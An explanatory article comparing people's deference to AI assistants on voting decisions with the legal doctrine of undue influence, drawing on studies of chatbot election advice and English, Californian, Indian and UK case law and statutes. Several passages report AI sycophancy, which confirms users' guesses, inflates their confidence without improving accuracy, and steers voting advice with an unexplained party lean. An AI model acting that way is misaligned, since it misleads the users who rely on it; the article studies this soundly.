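# Perceived authority of AI assistants as a channel of undue influence

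## What it means to treat an AI assistant as an authority

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Many people trust its answers much as they would trust those of a doctor or a well-read friend, and some now do so when deciding how to vote. Undue influence is a legal concept for a related situation between people, in which one person gains or uses influence over another's decision so that it does not count as the other's own free choice. This can happen without threats or lies, because trust in someone's standing can be enough.

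NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (October 2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours one September evening going through the midterm races with ChatGPT. He already used it for meal planning and job hunting, but it had once refused to talk politics with him at all. This time it replied that it should not try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but that it could investigate candidates by criteria he chose, compare evidence and talk through his priorities. Johnson said that he usually votes Republican, except for candidates of the Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigration. For the Senate race, ChatGPT summarised Shelley Moore Capito's record on border enforcement. Rachel Fetty Anderson had published less on the subject, and ChatGPT declined to assume that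 she held standard Democratic positions.

Johnson doubted the chatbot's neutrality. He called it "just kind of a people pleaser" and, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026), also said that whatever the user leans towards, "it will speak positively about it". In a September survey that Tech Times UK cites, about one voter in five reported consulting chatbots for election news and voting. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in only 3.9% of 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. Most of it involved practical requests for information, drafts and help with documents. The conversations come from public collections and do not represent all users.

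### Four reasons for adopting an answer

Suppose Johnson had then voted for the candidate who came out best in the chatbot's answer that evening. An observer would see that the vote matched the answer, but at least four different things could explain the match.

The arguments may have convinced him. In that case, he read the account of Capito's record, judged it sound and found that it settled the matter. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), David Rand, a Cornell researcher who studies political persuasion by AI, says the models persuade people this way, by producing factual claims and explaining them clearly.

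Or he may have followed the answer because it came from ChatGPT, which he trusted as an authority. Some voters in the same article talk about AI assistants this way. Jeremiah Hain, a psychotherapist in Los Angeles, said of ChatGPT, "I actually respect its intelligence, I guess." Robert Siebelink, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor, filled in his ballot with Claude's help in under half an hour and compared it to "some political expert that knew all of the research".

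A libertarian voter in Atlanta asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian and got a name. Afterwards he "felt a bit lazy" and was unsure that everything was correct, but he used the answer anyway, perhaps because checking it was too much trouble. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) restates an old explanation from political science for this behavior: voters have little selfish reason to learn about policy, because learning takes time and a single vote almost never changes an election.

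Finally, the answer may have agreed with what he already thought. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested the effect of such agreement. They asked 557 participants to find the rule behind a set of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and between rounds a chatbot gave them another set of numbers. When the sets came from a random list that ignored the guess, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in its default behaviour, only 5.9% did, but participants' confidence still rose.

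The mechanism doesn't require the user to be irrational. Someone who guesses "numbers rising by two" and receives 8-10-12 sees a confirmation, but a chatbot that picks examples to fit the guess would have offered 8-10-12 whether or not the guess was right. In Batista and Griffiths's notation, an honest source draws its example *d* from the true process, while a sycophantic one draws it from *p*(*d*|*h\**), where *h\** is the user's own hypothesis. A user who updates by Bayes' rule as if the example were independent evidence becomes more confident in *h\** with every round. Averaged over all the guesses people might bring, belief is the same after the example as before it, so the group gets no closer to the truth. Applying this result to voting is an extrapolation, because a ballot, unlike a number puzzle, has no right answer. Batista makes that extrapolation in the NPR report, warning that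 voters may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

Of these four reasons, only trust in the assistant's standing is deference to authority. The difference matters because each reason can lead people wrong in a different way. Someone who was convinced by arguments can repeat them and can be persuaded by better ones. Someone who trusted the source will accept a wrong answer as easily as a right one, so it matters whether the source deserves that trust on the subject. If the obstacle is the effort of checking, making it easier to check may be enough. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter, followed some of Claude's links before relying on its summary, and still finished in an hour what had taken about twenty hours at the previous election. If the assistant only agreed with the person, it may have changed how firmly they hold the view but not the view itself.

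In practice, people adopt an assistant's answers for mixed reasons. Hain cited both respect for the chatbot's intelligence and a lack of time. Counting every adopted answer as deference therefore overstates how much authority assistants have, but counting only the cases where deference was the sole reason would leave almost none.

### Influence, persuasion, manipulation, reliance, deference

Influence, the broadest of these terms, covers any effect on what a person believes or does. For example, researchers at the University of Washington had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a standard ChatGPT, a version with a liberal bias or one with a conservative bias. Members of both parties who used a biased version were more likely to lean towards its bias than those who used the standard one. The result alone doesn't show which of the four reasons produced this influence.

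Persuasion is influence that a person could, in theory, resist. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) call it rational when it relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulative when it exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) give examples of both in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. An assistant persuades rationally if it explains how physical activity benefits the heart, whereas a fitness assistant built to maximise engagement manipulates if it hides the risks of overtraining and exploits the user's worries about their body. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a human coach may do both in one session.

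Reliance means using a source's answer in a decision, for any reason. The Atlanta voter relied on ChatGPT while doubting it. Deference is narrower, and means adopting an answer because that source gave it, as when a patient accepts a diagnosis without following the doctor's reasoning. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine the same answer coming from someone else. If Siebelink would have dismissed the recommendation from a stranger at a bus stop, then Siebelink accepted it because of Claude's standing. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes users who range from treating AI as an instrument to deferring to it almost totally.

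An epistemic authority is a source whose word a person takes as a reason to believe something, instead of working it out themselves. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a calculator, which people trust instead of doing the sum. Philosophers often require more than trust. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts a definition from Christoph Jäger under which the source must actually be better placed than the person, in a particular field and at a particular time, and the person must correctly believe that it is able and willing to help. A source has apparent authority when people follow it because it seems better placed, whether or not it is. Gabriel and colleagues expect assistants to have considerable apparent authority because they draw on enormous amounts of text and write fluently in many registers, which leads people to overestimate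 the assistants' knowledge.

Linda Zagzebski and others hold that a real authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons, because if the source is right more often than you are, mixing in your own judgement only makes you right less often. Lange accepts the force of this argument but thinks such deference is too risky with AI, since a system that shows no hesitation and hides its reasoning gives users little sign of when it has failed. He proposes instead that users weigh the AI's answer alongside their other reasons and give it heavy weight by default. They would withhold deference when the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, when it shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they know something relevant that the system probably did not consider. Lange concludes that few current systems qualify as authorities.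 Greater ability alone would not change that conclusion, because it depends on validation and on users' means of spotting failure.

### Where deference is sensible and where it is not

Lange's conditions give different results for different civic questions, and climate policy supplies an example of each kind.

It is a settled fact, though a politically charged one, that human emissions are warming the planet. No voter can rerun the measurements, so every voter with a view on the question defers to somebody. An assistant that reports the science accurately is a reasonable source to defer to, and its answer is easy to check against outside sources. Even on plain facts, though, how much people defer to an assistant should depend on how well it performs. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study from before the 2026 midterms, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent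 answers to common questions from voters, although accuracy was improving.

Competent economists disagree on the empirical question of how much a particular carbon tax would slow economic growth. If an assistant gives a single figure, a comparably reliable source will usually contradict it. A voter who accepts that figure on trust loses sight of the dispute, which was the most useful thing to know. It is much safer to defer to an account of who disagrees and why.

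The German Longitudinal Election Study, a large survey of voters, asks on a scale from 1 to 11 whether the fight against climate change should take precedence even if it harms economic growth. This is a question of value, and no measurement could show that 3 is correct and 8 a mistake, so the argument from track record does not apply. Some people may judge such matters better than others, but there is no agreed method for identifying them, and elections exist partly to register what citizens themselves care about. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) distinguishes a tool that supports people's reasoning, while they keep the authority to say what counts as a good reason, from a participant whose contributions carry weight of their own. It finds no present justification for giving language models the second role. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens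 who habitually hand over the forming of their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and a weaker capacity to reason for themselves.

The choice of a candidate or party bundles all of this together, and adds tactics and judgements of character. Atkinson and Saproza tested how an assistant handles it. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes and spending, immigration and climate, with the importance each voter attached to each issue, and had it recommend a party. Their yardstick was congruence, the closeness of a voter to party *j*:

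Congruence*ⱼ* = −Σ*ₖ* *wₖ* · |*xₖ* − *zⱼₖ*|

Here *xₖ* is the voter's position on issue *k*, *zⱼₖ* is the party's position as experts rate it, and *wₖ* is the importance of the issue to the voter. A score of zero means perfect agreement, and a voter at 3 on the climate scale who gives the issue an importance of 5 loses 15 points against a party at 6.

For a slim majority of respondents, Gemini named a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and the benefit was greater among people with little interest in politics or little formal education. Its advice risked a worse match in just over 10% of cases. These gains are real, though they cover only three issues, and they support a point made in The Philadelphia Inquirer by Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia, that most voters would not otherwise spend hours doing research in the county clerk's office. But Gemini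 also recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the standard formula did and hardly ever recommended the smaller parties Die Linke and BSW, and nobody can trace why. A voting advice application, which matches a voter's stated views with party positions by a published method, can also lean toward some parties, but its users can check the calculation. Everyone who defers to Gemini takes on the same lean and has no means of noticing it.

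### The comparison with undue influence

If a voter follows an assistant's honest answer because of the assistant's standing, the assistant has neither manipulated the voter in the obvious sense nor rationally persuaded them, since its reasons did not affect the voter's decision. When both parties are people, the law of undue influence covers much of the ground between manipulation and rational persuasion. It concerns relationships in which one party trusts, depends on or is dominated by another, and what the stronger party gained or brought about. Does trust in an assistant's standing work like the trust that this law regulates?

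Court decisions and statutes establish what that law requires, but whether people's behaviour towards assistants fits it is an empirical question. Experiments on advice-taking can keep the advice the same and change only its supposed source. Studies of doctors and other professionals show whether expertise protects people from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as they otherwise would. Experiments in political persuasion can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of their source. Surveys and conversation records show how often people defer outside the laboratory.

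Audits record what assistants tell people. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask their own accounts the same election questions in the last days before the midterms, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. This design can show whether two voters who consult what they take to be the same authority get different answers. Only the other kinds of study can measure whether either voter then follows the answer.

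## How courts decide that influence was undue

English common law at first protected people only against duress, which then meant blatant physical coercion such as violence. The courts of equity, which supplemented the common law, extended that protection to subtler kinds of persuasion. The leading modern statement of the doctrine of undue influence is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, heard eight appeals together. In each, a wife had given a bank security over her share of the family home for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said she had signed under his undue influence.

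Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all five judges supported, said that a court examines how a person came to intend a transaction. If someone produced that intention by unacceptable means, the transaction does not stand. The means are unacceptable whenever the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought a more precise definition impossible because people gain and use influence in too many different ways. Election and consumer statutes give "undue influence" their own meanings, but the doctrine he described deals with gifts, contracts and wills.

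### Actual and presumed undue influence

Actual undue influence is overt pressure or coercion, such as an unlawful threat. The claimant has to prove it, which is difficult when nobody else was in the room. In *Hart v Burbidge*, summarised in Maitland Chambers' *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013), a mother gave her daughter and son-in-law money to buy a house, which left nothing for two gifts in her will to other family members. The judge found no evidence that the daughter had coerced her mother or turned her against the daughter's brothers, so the claim of actual undue influence failed. The judge then considered presumed undue influence.

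Presumed undue influence comes from a relationship in which one person has gained influence over another. Someone who trusts another person to look after her affairs tends to agree to whatever he proposes, and he can exploit that without pressing her. Because there may be no overt act for a witness to see, the courts let the claimant rely on an inference. She must show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained ascendancy over her, and that the transaction calls for an explanation because their relationship does not readily account for it. He must then produce evidence that she decided freely. If he cannot, the court concludes that undue influence brought the transaction about.

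Lord Nicholls illustrated this with *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), in which an impoverished father persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his mortgage debts. The children won, although the judge had no direct evidence of pressure. None of them was fully free of their father's control, none seemed to know anything about business, and the father never came to court to explain himself.

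### *Allcard v Skinner* and the honest influencer

A father who uses his children's inheritance to pay his own debts looks like a wrongdoer even if nobody heard him pressure them, but the defendant in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887) did not. In "Allcard v Skinner", Allen (2022) describes how a priest introduced Miss Allcard, who was 26 and had recently inherited from her wealthy father, to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood. She formally joined in 1870 and accepted its vow of poverty and rule of obedience. From 1871 she gave large sums of money and railway stock to Miss Skinner, the Mother Superior, who spent the money on the sisterhood's religious and charitable work. Miss Allcard left in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued to recover £10,171.

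The trial judge, Justice Kekewich, decided against her. He gave most weight to the period before she joined, when she had learned what the vows required and had discussed them with her brother, a barrister. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the evidence showed her to be unusually intelligent. A London correspondent, in a report held in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, expected reasonable people to think the result righteous.

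The Court of Appeal disagreed with his reasoning. By the time of the appeal, the dispute concerned only two gifts of railway stock, and Lord Justice Bowen held that the court should examine Miss Allcard's condition when she made them in 1874. By then she was living under a rule that forbade her to seek advice outside the sisterhood without the Superior's consent. She had once chosen that life freely, but this did not establish that she was free when she gave away the stock.

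In Allcard v Skinner, the judges found that nobody had pressured Miss Allcard to enter the sisterhood or stay in it, and that Miss Skinner had not used the gifts for personal gain. They still presumed undue influence because of the religious relationship, and Miss Skinner could not rebut the presumption because Miss Allcard had received no adequate independent advice. But Miss Allcard lost the case because she waited six years after leaving the sisterhood to ask for her property back.

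Lord Justice Cotton said that the court intervenes in such cases on grounds of public policy, to prevent people from abusing these relationships, and "not on the ground that any wrongful act has in fact been committed". Lord Justice Bowen called the rule a fetter on the recipient's conscience, not a restriction on the giver. Someone who holds great influence over another person can therefore lose a gift from them even without having acted dishonestly.

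*Etridge* is in some tension with this. Lord Nicholls wrote there that undue influence "has a connotation of impropriety" and means that someone has misused influence. He described the typical defendant as a person who betrays a trust by preferring his own interests. Yet the Court of Appeal returned to Cotton's view soon afterwards. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002, available on BAILII), Sir Martin Nourse opened his judgment by complaining of "continuing misconceptions" and quoted Cotton to correct them. Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others* reports a case two years later in which a woman who had received a gift protested that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. The court replied that its intervention did not depend on any dishonest or wrongful act. On these authorities, good faith alone is no defence once the presumption has arisen.

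An Australian court went further in *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna* (2002), which Allen also discusses. A follower of Hare Krishna read scriptures about giving and gave her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a Hare Krishna community. They had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood the teaching. Justice Bryson saw no exploitation or impropriety on their part, but he gave great weight to the size and imprudence of the gift and found undue influence despite their warning.

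A letter in The Spectator's *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887) defended the judges by distinguishing "the submission of the reason to an argument" from "the submission of the will of one person to the authority of another". It treated the first as ordinary persuasion and argued that the second justified the court's help even when the authority was blameless and the person had chosen it freely. The editor replied that nothing showed Miss Allcard had submitted to authority in giving to her own charity, and that investors who follow "an acute man of the world" yield to authority far more certainly than she did. His objection has some force because courts cannot measure how far a person submitted, so they infer it from the relationship and from what the person gave up.

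### Which relationships count

In some relationships the claimant does not have to prove that they trusted the other party. Lord Nicholls named parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. Allen adds religious adviser and follower, a category that *Allcard* confirmed. Courts presume that the parent, solicitor or priest had influence, and no evidence can rebut that presumption. They do not presume misuse, so the claimant must still point to a transaction that calls for an explanation.

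In all these relationships, one party is vulnerable and dependent, and nobody would normally expect that party to make the other a substantial gift. Marriage is not on the list because it lacks the second feature. Courts have long recognised that husbands have often had great influence over their wives, but it is not strange for a wife to give her husband a large benefit out of affection.

In any other relationship, the claimant has to prove the influence, and how much she trusted the other party matters more than what the relationship is called. A bank may have this kind of influence over a customer, but only in exceptional cases. In *Johnson v Buttress* (1936), an Australian case that Allen describes, a man of 67 who could not read had given land to the person who looked after his business affairs. The High Court of Australia found that the relationship raised the presumption, and the gift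 failed.

Undue influence does not require trust, since the doctrine also covers the exploitation of a vulnerable person. Lord Nicholls listed the expressions that judges have used: trust and confidence, reliance, dependence or vulnerability on one side, and ascendancy, domination or control on the other. He considered none of them perfect or complete.

### A transaction that calls for an explanation

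Trust alone does not raise the presumption of undue influence. Under the test that Lord Justice Lindley set in *Allcard*, the burden shifts only if a gift is too large to account for by friendship, relationship, charity or the other ordinary motives of ordinary people. Lord Nicholls kept this test because he thought a rule based on trust alone would rightly invite ridicule. It would cast suspicion on a child's birthday present to a parent or a patient's agreement to pay a doctor's reasonable fee. The worse the transaction is for the vulnerable party, the stronger the explanation has to be.

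By this standard, a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily call for an explanation. She takes on a heavy liability and receives nothing directly in return, but if the business supports the family she has good reasons to help it. A husband's overoptimistic forecasts for his firm do not make his influence undue either, because some exaggeration is natural. His influence can be undue if he describes the transaction inaccurately, or if she has left the family's finances to him and he decides for both of them in his own favour.

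Allen considers the threshold hard to defend in principle, because abusing someone's trust is equally wrong whether the gift is large or small. But the threshold only determines who has to produce the evidence, so someone who gave a small sum can still recover it by proving that the other party actually exercised undue influence.

### When independent advice is enough

To rebut the presumption, the stronger party must prove that the other person acted independently and understood what she was doing. Simply asserting this is rarely enough. In a family case reported by Estates Gazette, a daughter said her mother had arranged matters freely and with full knowledge. The court would not give the daughter the benefit of the doubt, because she had the burden of proof. Defendants most often try to meet that burden by showing that the other person took independent advice beforehand.

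In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1929), the donor had received legal advice, but it was not enough to rule out undue influence. The case went from Singapore to the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for British colonies. A Malay woman, described in the judgment in Supreme Today's *Inche Noriah binte Mohamed Tahir Versus Shaik Allie bin Omar bin Abdullah* (1928) as "wholly illiterate and of great age", had signed a deed in 1922 giving land to her late husband's nephew. He managed all her affairs, according to the legal commentary *Fiduciary Relationships*. One solicitor drafted the deed. Another, acting in good faith, witnessed it after establishing that she understood it and was signing freely.

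But the second solicitor had not asked enough questions to discover that the land was almost everything she owned. He also had not told her that she could leave it to her nephew by will, which would have benefited the nephew just as much while letting her keep the land for life and change her mind. The gift failed because the solicitor, though honest and qualified, had explained the deed correctly without knowing the facts that made it a bad idea.

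Advice can also fail to free a person from influence. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls observed that a person may fully understand a proposed transaction, such as a large gift, and still go through with it under someone else's influence. Whether the advice had what he called "an emancipating effect" is a question of fact in each case.

The best-known part of *Etridge* concerns when a wife's claim that her husband unduly influenced her also defeats a bank's charge over the home. The Lords held that a bank should take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, even if there is no sign of abuse. The same applies to husbands who guarantee their wives' debts and to unmarried couples. The courts had already extended the idea to employment in *Credit Lyonnais v Burch* (1997), in which a junior employee had guaranteed her employer's overdraft without limit and put up her flat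 as security.

Since banks did not want to explain the risks to wives themselves, the Lords allowed them to rely on a solicitor and set out a "core minimum" for the solicitor's advice:

- The solicitor explains the documents and what they could lead to in practice, including the loss of her home and bankruptcy.
- The solicitor goes through the seriousness of the risks: the purpose, amount and terms of the loan, the bank's power to change them without consulting her, the extent of her liability, her own means and whatever else could repay the debt.
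- The solicitor states clearly that she has a choice and that the decision is hers alone.
- The solicitor checks whether she wishes to go ahead or would rather negotiate, for instance for a lower limit on her liability, and confirms nothing to the bank without her authority.

The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and speak in plain language. The bank must write to the wife directly, explain why it wants a solicitor's confirmation and ask her to choose the solicitor. It must give the solicitor the financial details and pass on any suspicion that her husband has misled her. Then it must obtain the solicitor's written confirmation.

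Counsel for the wives had argued that legal advice was often perfunctory, that the banks knew it, and that the system was a charade. The Lords accepted that some of the advice had been disturbingly poor, so they spelled out what it should cover. But they rejected the Court of Appeal's view that solicitors should satisfy themselves that the wife was free from improper influence, and otherwise refuse to act. Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far, because solicitors lack the means to investigate a marriage, many wives would resent the questions, and an adult may make an unwise decision for her own reasons. He thought a solicitor should refuse to act only where it is glaringly obvious that the wife is being grievously wronged. He also allowed the wife's solicitor to act for the husband if there was no conflict of interest, because separate lawyers cost more and some wives prefer a solicitor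 they know.

These steps protect the bank's security and make sure the wife knows the risks, but they do not prove that she decided freely. Lord Nicholls acknowledged that they could not eliminate undue influence. A defendant who was the source of the influence, like the nephew in *Inche Noriah*, has to meet a harder test and show that the other person made an independent decision.

### High pressure: *Odorizzi v Bloomfield School District*

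American courts inherited much of this law, but the California Court of Appeal, in *Odorizzi v Bloomfield School District* (1966), described undue influence mainly in terms of pressure. Police had arrested elementary school teacher Donald Odorizzi on charges of homosexual activity. By his account, he had just been questioned, booked and released on bail, and had not slept for forty hours, when the district superintendent and the principal of his school came to his apartment. They told him they had his best interests at heart and there was no time to consult a lawyer. They said the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned immediately, in which case the incident would not harm his chances of teaching elsewhere. He resigned. A court dismissed the charges the following month, and the district refused to take him back.

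The Court of Appeal rejected his claims of duress, fraud and mistake. The district was entitled to begin dismissal proceedings, so its threat to do so was lawful, and employment alone does not create a relationship of confidence. But he could still argue undue influence, which the court defined as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". The court took the idea from an 1868 English will case, and English judges still use it. The law firm Kingsley Napley describes a recent case in which a woman moved in with her bereaved mother, who became increasingly isolated. The judge found that the mother had signed her will because her volition had been overcome "without convincing her judgment".

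In *Odorizzi* the court looked for two elements, unusual weakness in one party and excessive pressure from the other. A great deal of one can make up for little of the other. It then listed seven signs of what it called overpersuasion:

1. discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time
2. completion of the transaction in an unusual place
3. an insistent demand to finish at once
4. extreme emphasis on the bad consequences of delay
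5. several persuaders against one person
6. the absence of anyone to advise the weaker party
7. statements that there is no time to consult financial advisers or lawyers

No single sign is decisive, but several at once may show that the persuasion was excessive. If the superintendent had called Odorizzi to the office a day or two later, during business hours, explained the options and let him consult a lawyer overnight, Odorizzi would probably have had no case. The court also warned against using the doctrine to escape bad bargains. A woman who buys a dress on impulse cannot return it because the saleswoman used all her wiles, and a man who buys desert land in the hope that it will become another Palm Springs cannot undo the purchase if it doesn't. The court ruled that Odorizzi had a claim if he could prove his account, but did not decide whether the account was true.

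### California's four factors

Odorizzi's claim rested on a provision of California's Civil Code that dates from 1872. The provision, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), lists three kinds of undue influence. Two are taking unfair advantage of someone's weakness of mind and taking unfair advantage of their distress. The other, which is closer to *Allcard*, is using a person's confidence, or a "real or apparent authority over him", to obtain an unfair advantage.

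California's Probate Code long had no definition of undue influence of its own. According to a report from that period (available from California Courts, 2024), undue influence was hard to prove because it lacked a definition and happens behind closed doors. A new definition took effect in January 2014 (Quinn and Heisler, *Undue Influence*, 2019). It covers "excessive persuasion" that overcomes another person's free will and results in inequity. The legislature put it in both the Probate Code and section 15610.70 of the Welfare and Institutions Code, among the state's laws on the abuse of elders and dependent adults. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Welfare and Institutions Code* (2026) still contains the same definition.

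A judge who applies section 15610.70 must consider four factors, for which FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* (2025) provides the full list of possible evidence:

| Factor | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of the victim | Illness, age, education, emotional distress, isolation, dependency; whether the influencer knew or should have known |
| Apparent authority of the influencer | Status as a fiduciary, family member, care provider, health or legal professional, spiritual adviser, expert |
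| Actions or tactics | Control of medication, sleep, information or contact with others; affection or intimidation; haste, secrecy or claims of expertise in changing property rights |
| Equity of the result | Economic harm, departure from the victim's earlier intentions, poor value for what the victim gave |

Quinn and Heisler point out that a judge can find undue influence without all four. An unfair result, however, is never sufficient by itself.

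California is stricter about wills. The Supreme Court of California has held that general influence, "however strong and controlling", does not invalidate a will unless someone used it directly to procure the will. California courts can also presume undue influence, but the challenger must prove more than in English gift cases. According to a 2019 appeal decision quoted by the legal research service Alexi, the challenger must show that the alleged influencer had a confidential relationship with the person who made the will, actively participated in getting it prepared or signed, and benefited unduly.

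### Apparent authority and its other names

Section 15610.70 lists expertise twice, as a form of apparent authority and, when someone claims it to bring about a change in property rights, as a tactic. An expert may have no power to give orders, so the section covers people whose standing leads others to follow their advice as well as people with power over others, such as guardians and employers.

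Under section 15610.70, apparent authority is evidence of why someone gave in. In agency law, the term instead means a power to bind an employer or other principal that someone seems to have because of how the principal has behaved. If a shop has let its manager order stock for years and then privately forbids it, a supplier who doesn't know about the change can still hold the shop to the next order. The rule protects the supplier's reasonable assumption about the manager's powers, whether or not the supplier admired the manager or felt free to refuse.

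When influence comes from a person's standing, English judges speak of trust and confidence or of ascendancy. In *Johnson v Buttress*, the Chief Justice of Australia spoke of the "dominion" that one person can exercise because another trusts him. Courts do not appear to use the phrase "indirect authority", which people sometimes apply to this kind of influence.

### A financial adviser under both tests

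Suppose a 74-year-old widow has let a financial adviser manage her savings since her husband died three years ago. She signs what he sends her and consults nobody else. He suggests that she lend him three quarters of her savings for his property business, without security and at less interest than her bank pays. He believes the business will succeed. He answers her questions, tells her to take as long as she likes and never raises the subject again. A week later she signs because she regards him as the expert.

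In England, the relationships that Lord Nicholls named do not include that of financial adviser and client, so she would probably have to prove that she placed trust and confidence in her adviser. Three years of signing whatever he sent would be strong evidence. The loan plainly calls for an explanation, since people do not ordinarily lend most of what they own to their advisers on such terms. The adviser would then have to show that she decided independently. Neither his sincerity nor the week he gave her to think would be enough. A solicitor's advice might be enough if the solicitor had met her alone, known what share of her savings was at stake and told her about safer investments. If the solicitor had only explained the loan agreement, the advice would have the same defect as the advice in *Inche Noriah*. Without better evidence, the adviser would probably lose, and the court would set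 the loan aside.

The outcome under section 15610.70 is less certain. She is elderly, bereaved and dependent on him for financial decisions, and he knows it. He has the apparent authority of an expert, and the terms are poor. But his tactics were mild. He initiated the change and relied on his expertise to persuade her, without haste, secrecy or intimidation. Only one of the seven signs in *Odorizzi* is present, the lack of an outside adviser. A judge could still find for her on the other three factors, but the definition requires "excessive persuasion", and he would argue that one calm suggestion cannot be excessive. The section does not itself shift the burden of proof to him. The Civil Code might serve her better, because its first kind of undue influence requires only that he used her confidence, or his apparent authority over her, to obtain an unfair advantage.

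Now suppose he had recommended an ordinary share fund run by a company he has no connection with, and charged his usual fee. She signs just as readily, out of the same deference to him. In England nothing about the investment calls for an explanation, and in California there is no inequity, so she would have no claim for undue influence in either place, even if the fund lost a third of its value the following year.

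## Undue influence in election, consumer and AI law

A court cannot find and reverse one voter's secret ballot the way it can set aside the widow's loan to her adviser. The person who influenced the vote also usually has nothing a court could order them to return. Legislatures therefore made undue influence over voters an offence that can overturn a candidate's election, and they defined it differently from the courts of equity.

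### Election offences in the United Kingdom and India

The current British definition is section 114A of the *Representation of the People Act 1983*, which the *Elections Act 2022* inserted and which took effect on 1 November 2023. It does not apply to local elections in Scotland or Wales. A person is guilty if they do any of the following in order to make someone vote in a particular way or not vote, or to impede the free exercise of the vote in some other way:

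- use or threaten violence
- damage someone's property or reputation, cause them financial loss, or threaten to do so
- cause "spiritual injury" to someone or place "undue spiritual pressure" on them
- do anything else designed to intimidate someone
- do anything designed to deceive someone about the administration of an election.

The rule on deception is narrow. It covers someone who deliberately gives voters the wrong polling day, but not someone who lies to them about a candidate's tax plans.

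Section 123(2) of India's Representation of the People Act 1951 begins with a broader definition of undue influence, which covers any direct or indirect interference, or attempt to interfere, with the free exercise of an electoral right. This always includes threatening a voter with injury, such as social ostracism or expulsion from a caste or community, and leading a voter to believe that they will become an object of divine displeasure or spiritual censure. But the provision applies only to candidates, their agents and people who act with the consent of a candidate or election agent, so it does not cover an independent adviser.

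Both statutes mention spiritual influence, and neither mentions the influence of experts. Another British offence requires no pressure. Under the *Ballot Secrecy Act 2023*, it is a crime to be with a voter at a polling booth and intend to influence how they vote, though trying to influence a voter elsewhere would be ordinary canvassing.

### *Erlam v Rahman*

The closest precedent for the use of authority to influence voters is *Erlam & Ors v Rahman & Anor* (2015), a High Court case about the mayoral election in Tower Hamlets, east London. Lutfur Rahman won a second term as mayor in May 2014, beating Labour's John Biggs, and four voters petitioned to have the election set aside. Richard Mawrey QC, who heard the case as election commissioner, found that Muslim clerics had exerted undue spiritual influence on Rahman's behalf. He also found Rahman guilty, personally or through his agents, of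 bribery, vote fraud, false statements about Biggs and other offences.

Section 115 of the 1983 Act, then in force, prohibited inflicting or threatening "temporal or spiritual injury, damage, harm or loss" to induce a vote. Mawrey linked it to the civil law on gifts and wills. He said that undue influence, in its strict sense, is moral or religious pressure, or deception, that overbears the voter's mind and comes from "someone perceived by the voter to possess authority". On this account, the voter's perception of authority matters, whether or not the speaker really has it.

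His precedents were Irish cases. In one from County Longford in 1870, the judge held that a priest could advise and entreat voters, explain why one candidate was better and "throw the whole weight of his character into the scale". The priest could not threaten to withhold the sacraments, promise rewards in the hereafter or call a vote for someone a sin. Judges were stricter by 1892, when the Bishop of Meath wrote to his flock that no well-informed man could remain a Catholic and cling to Parnellism, the movement loyal to the late nationalist leader Charles Stewart Parnell. Judges voided two elections in Meath because of the letter.

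Mawrey concluded that clergy may argue for a candidate as any citizen may, but may not use the power of their office to convince believers that they have a religious duty to vote for him. He added that a court must consider the audience, because a traditional community that respects authority is easier to influence than a politically sophisticated one.

The main cleric in the case was Mr Hoque, chairman of the borough's Council of Mosques, who had supported Rahman at a public meeting and at a wedding reception. Both men denied that Hoque had urged faithful Muslims to vote for Rahman. But a guest's video of the wedding showed Hoque telling the guests that they would elect the mayor again and that the election was "to sustain our own existence".

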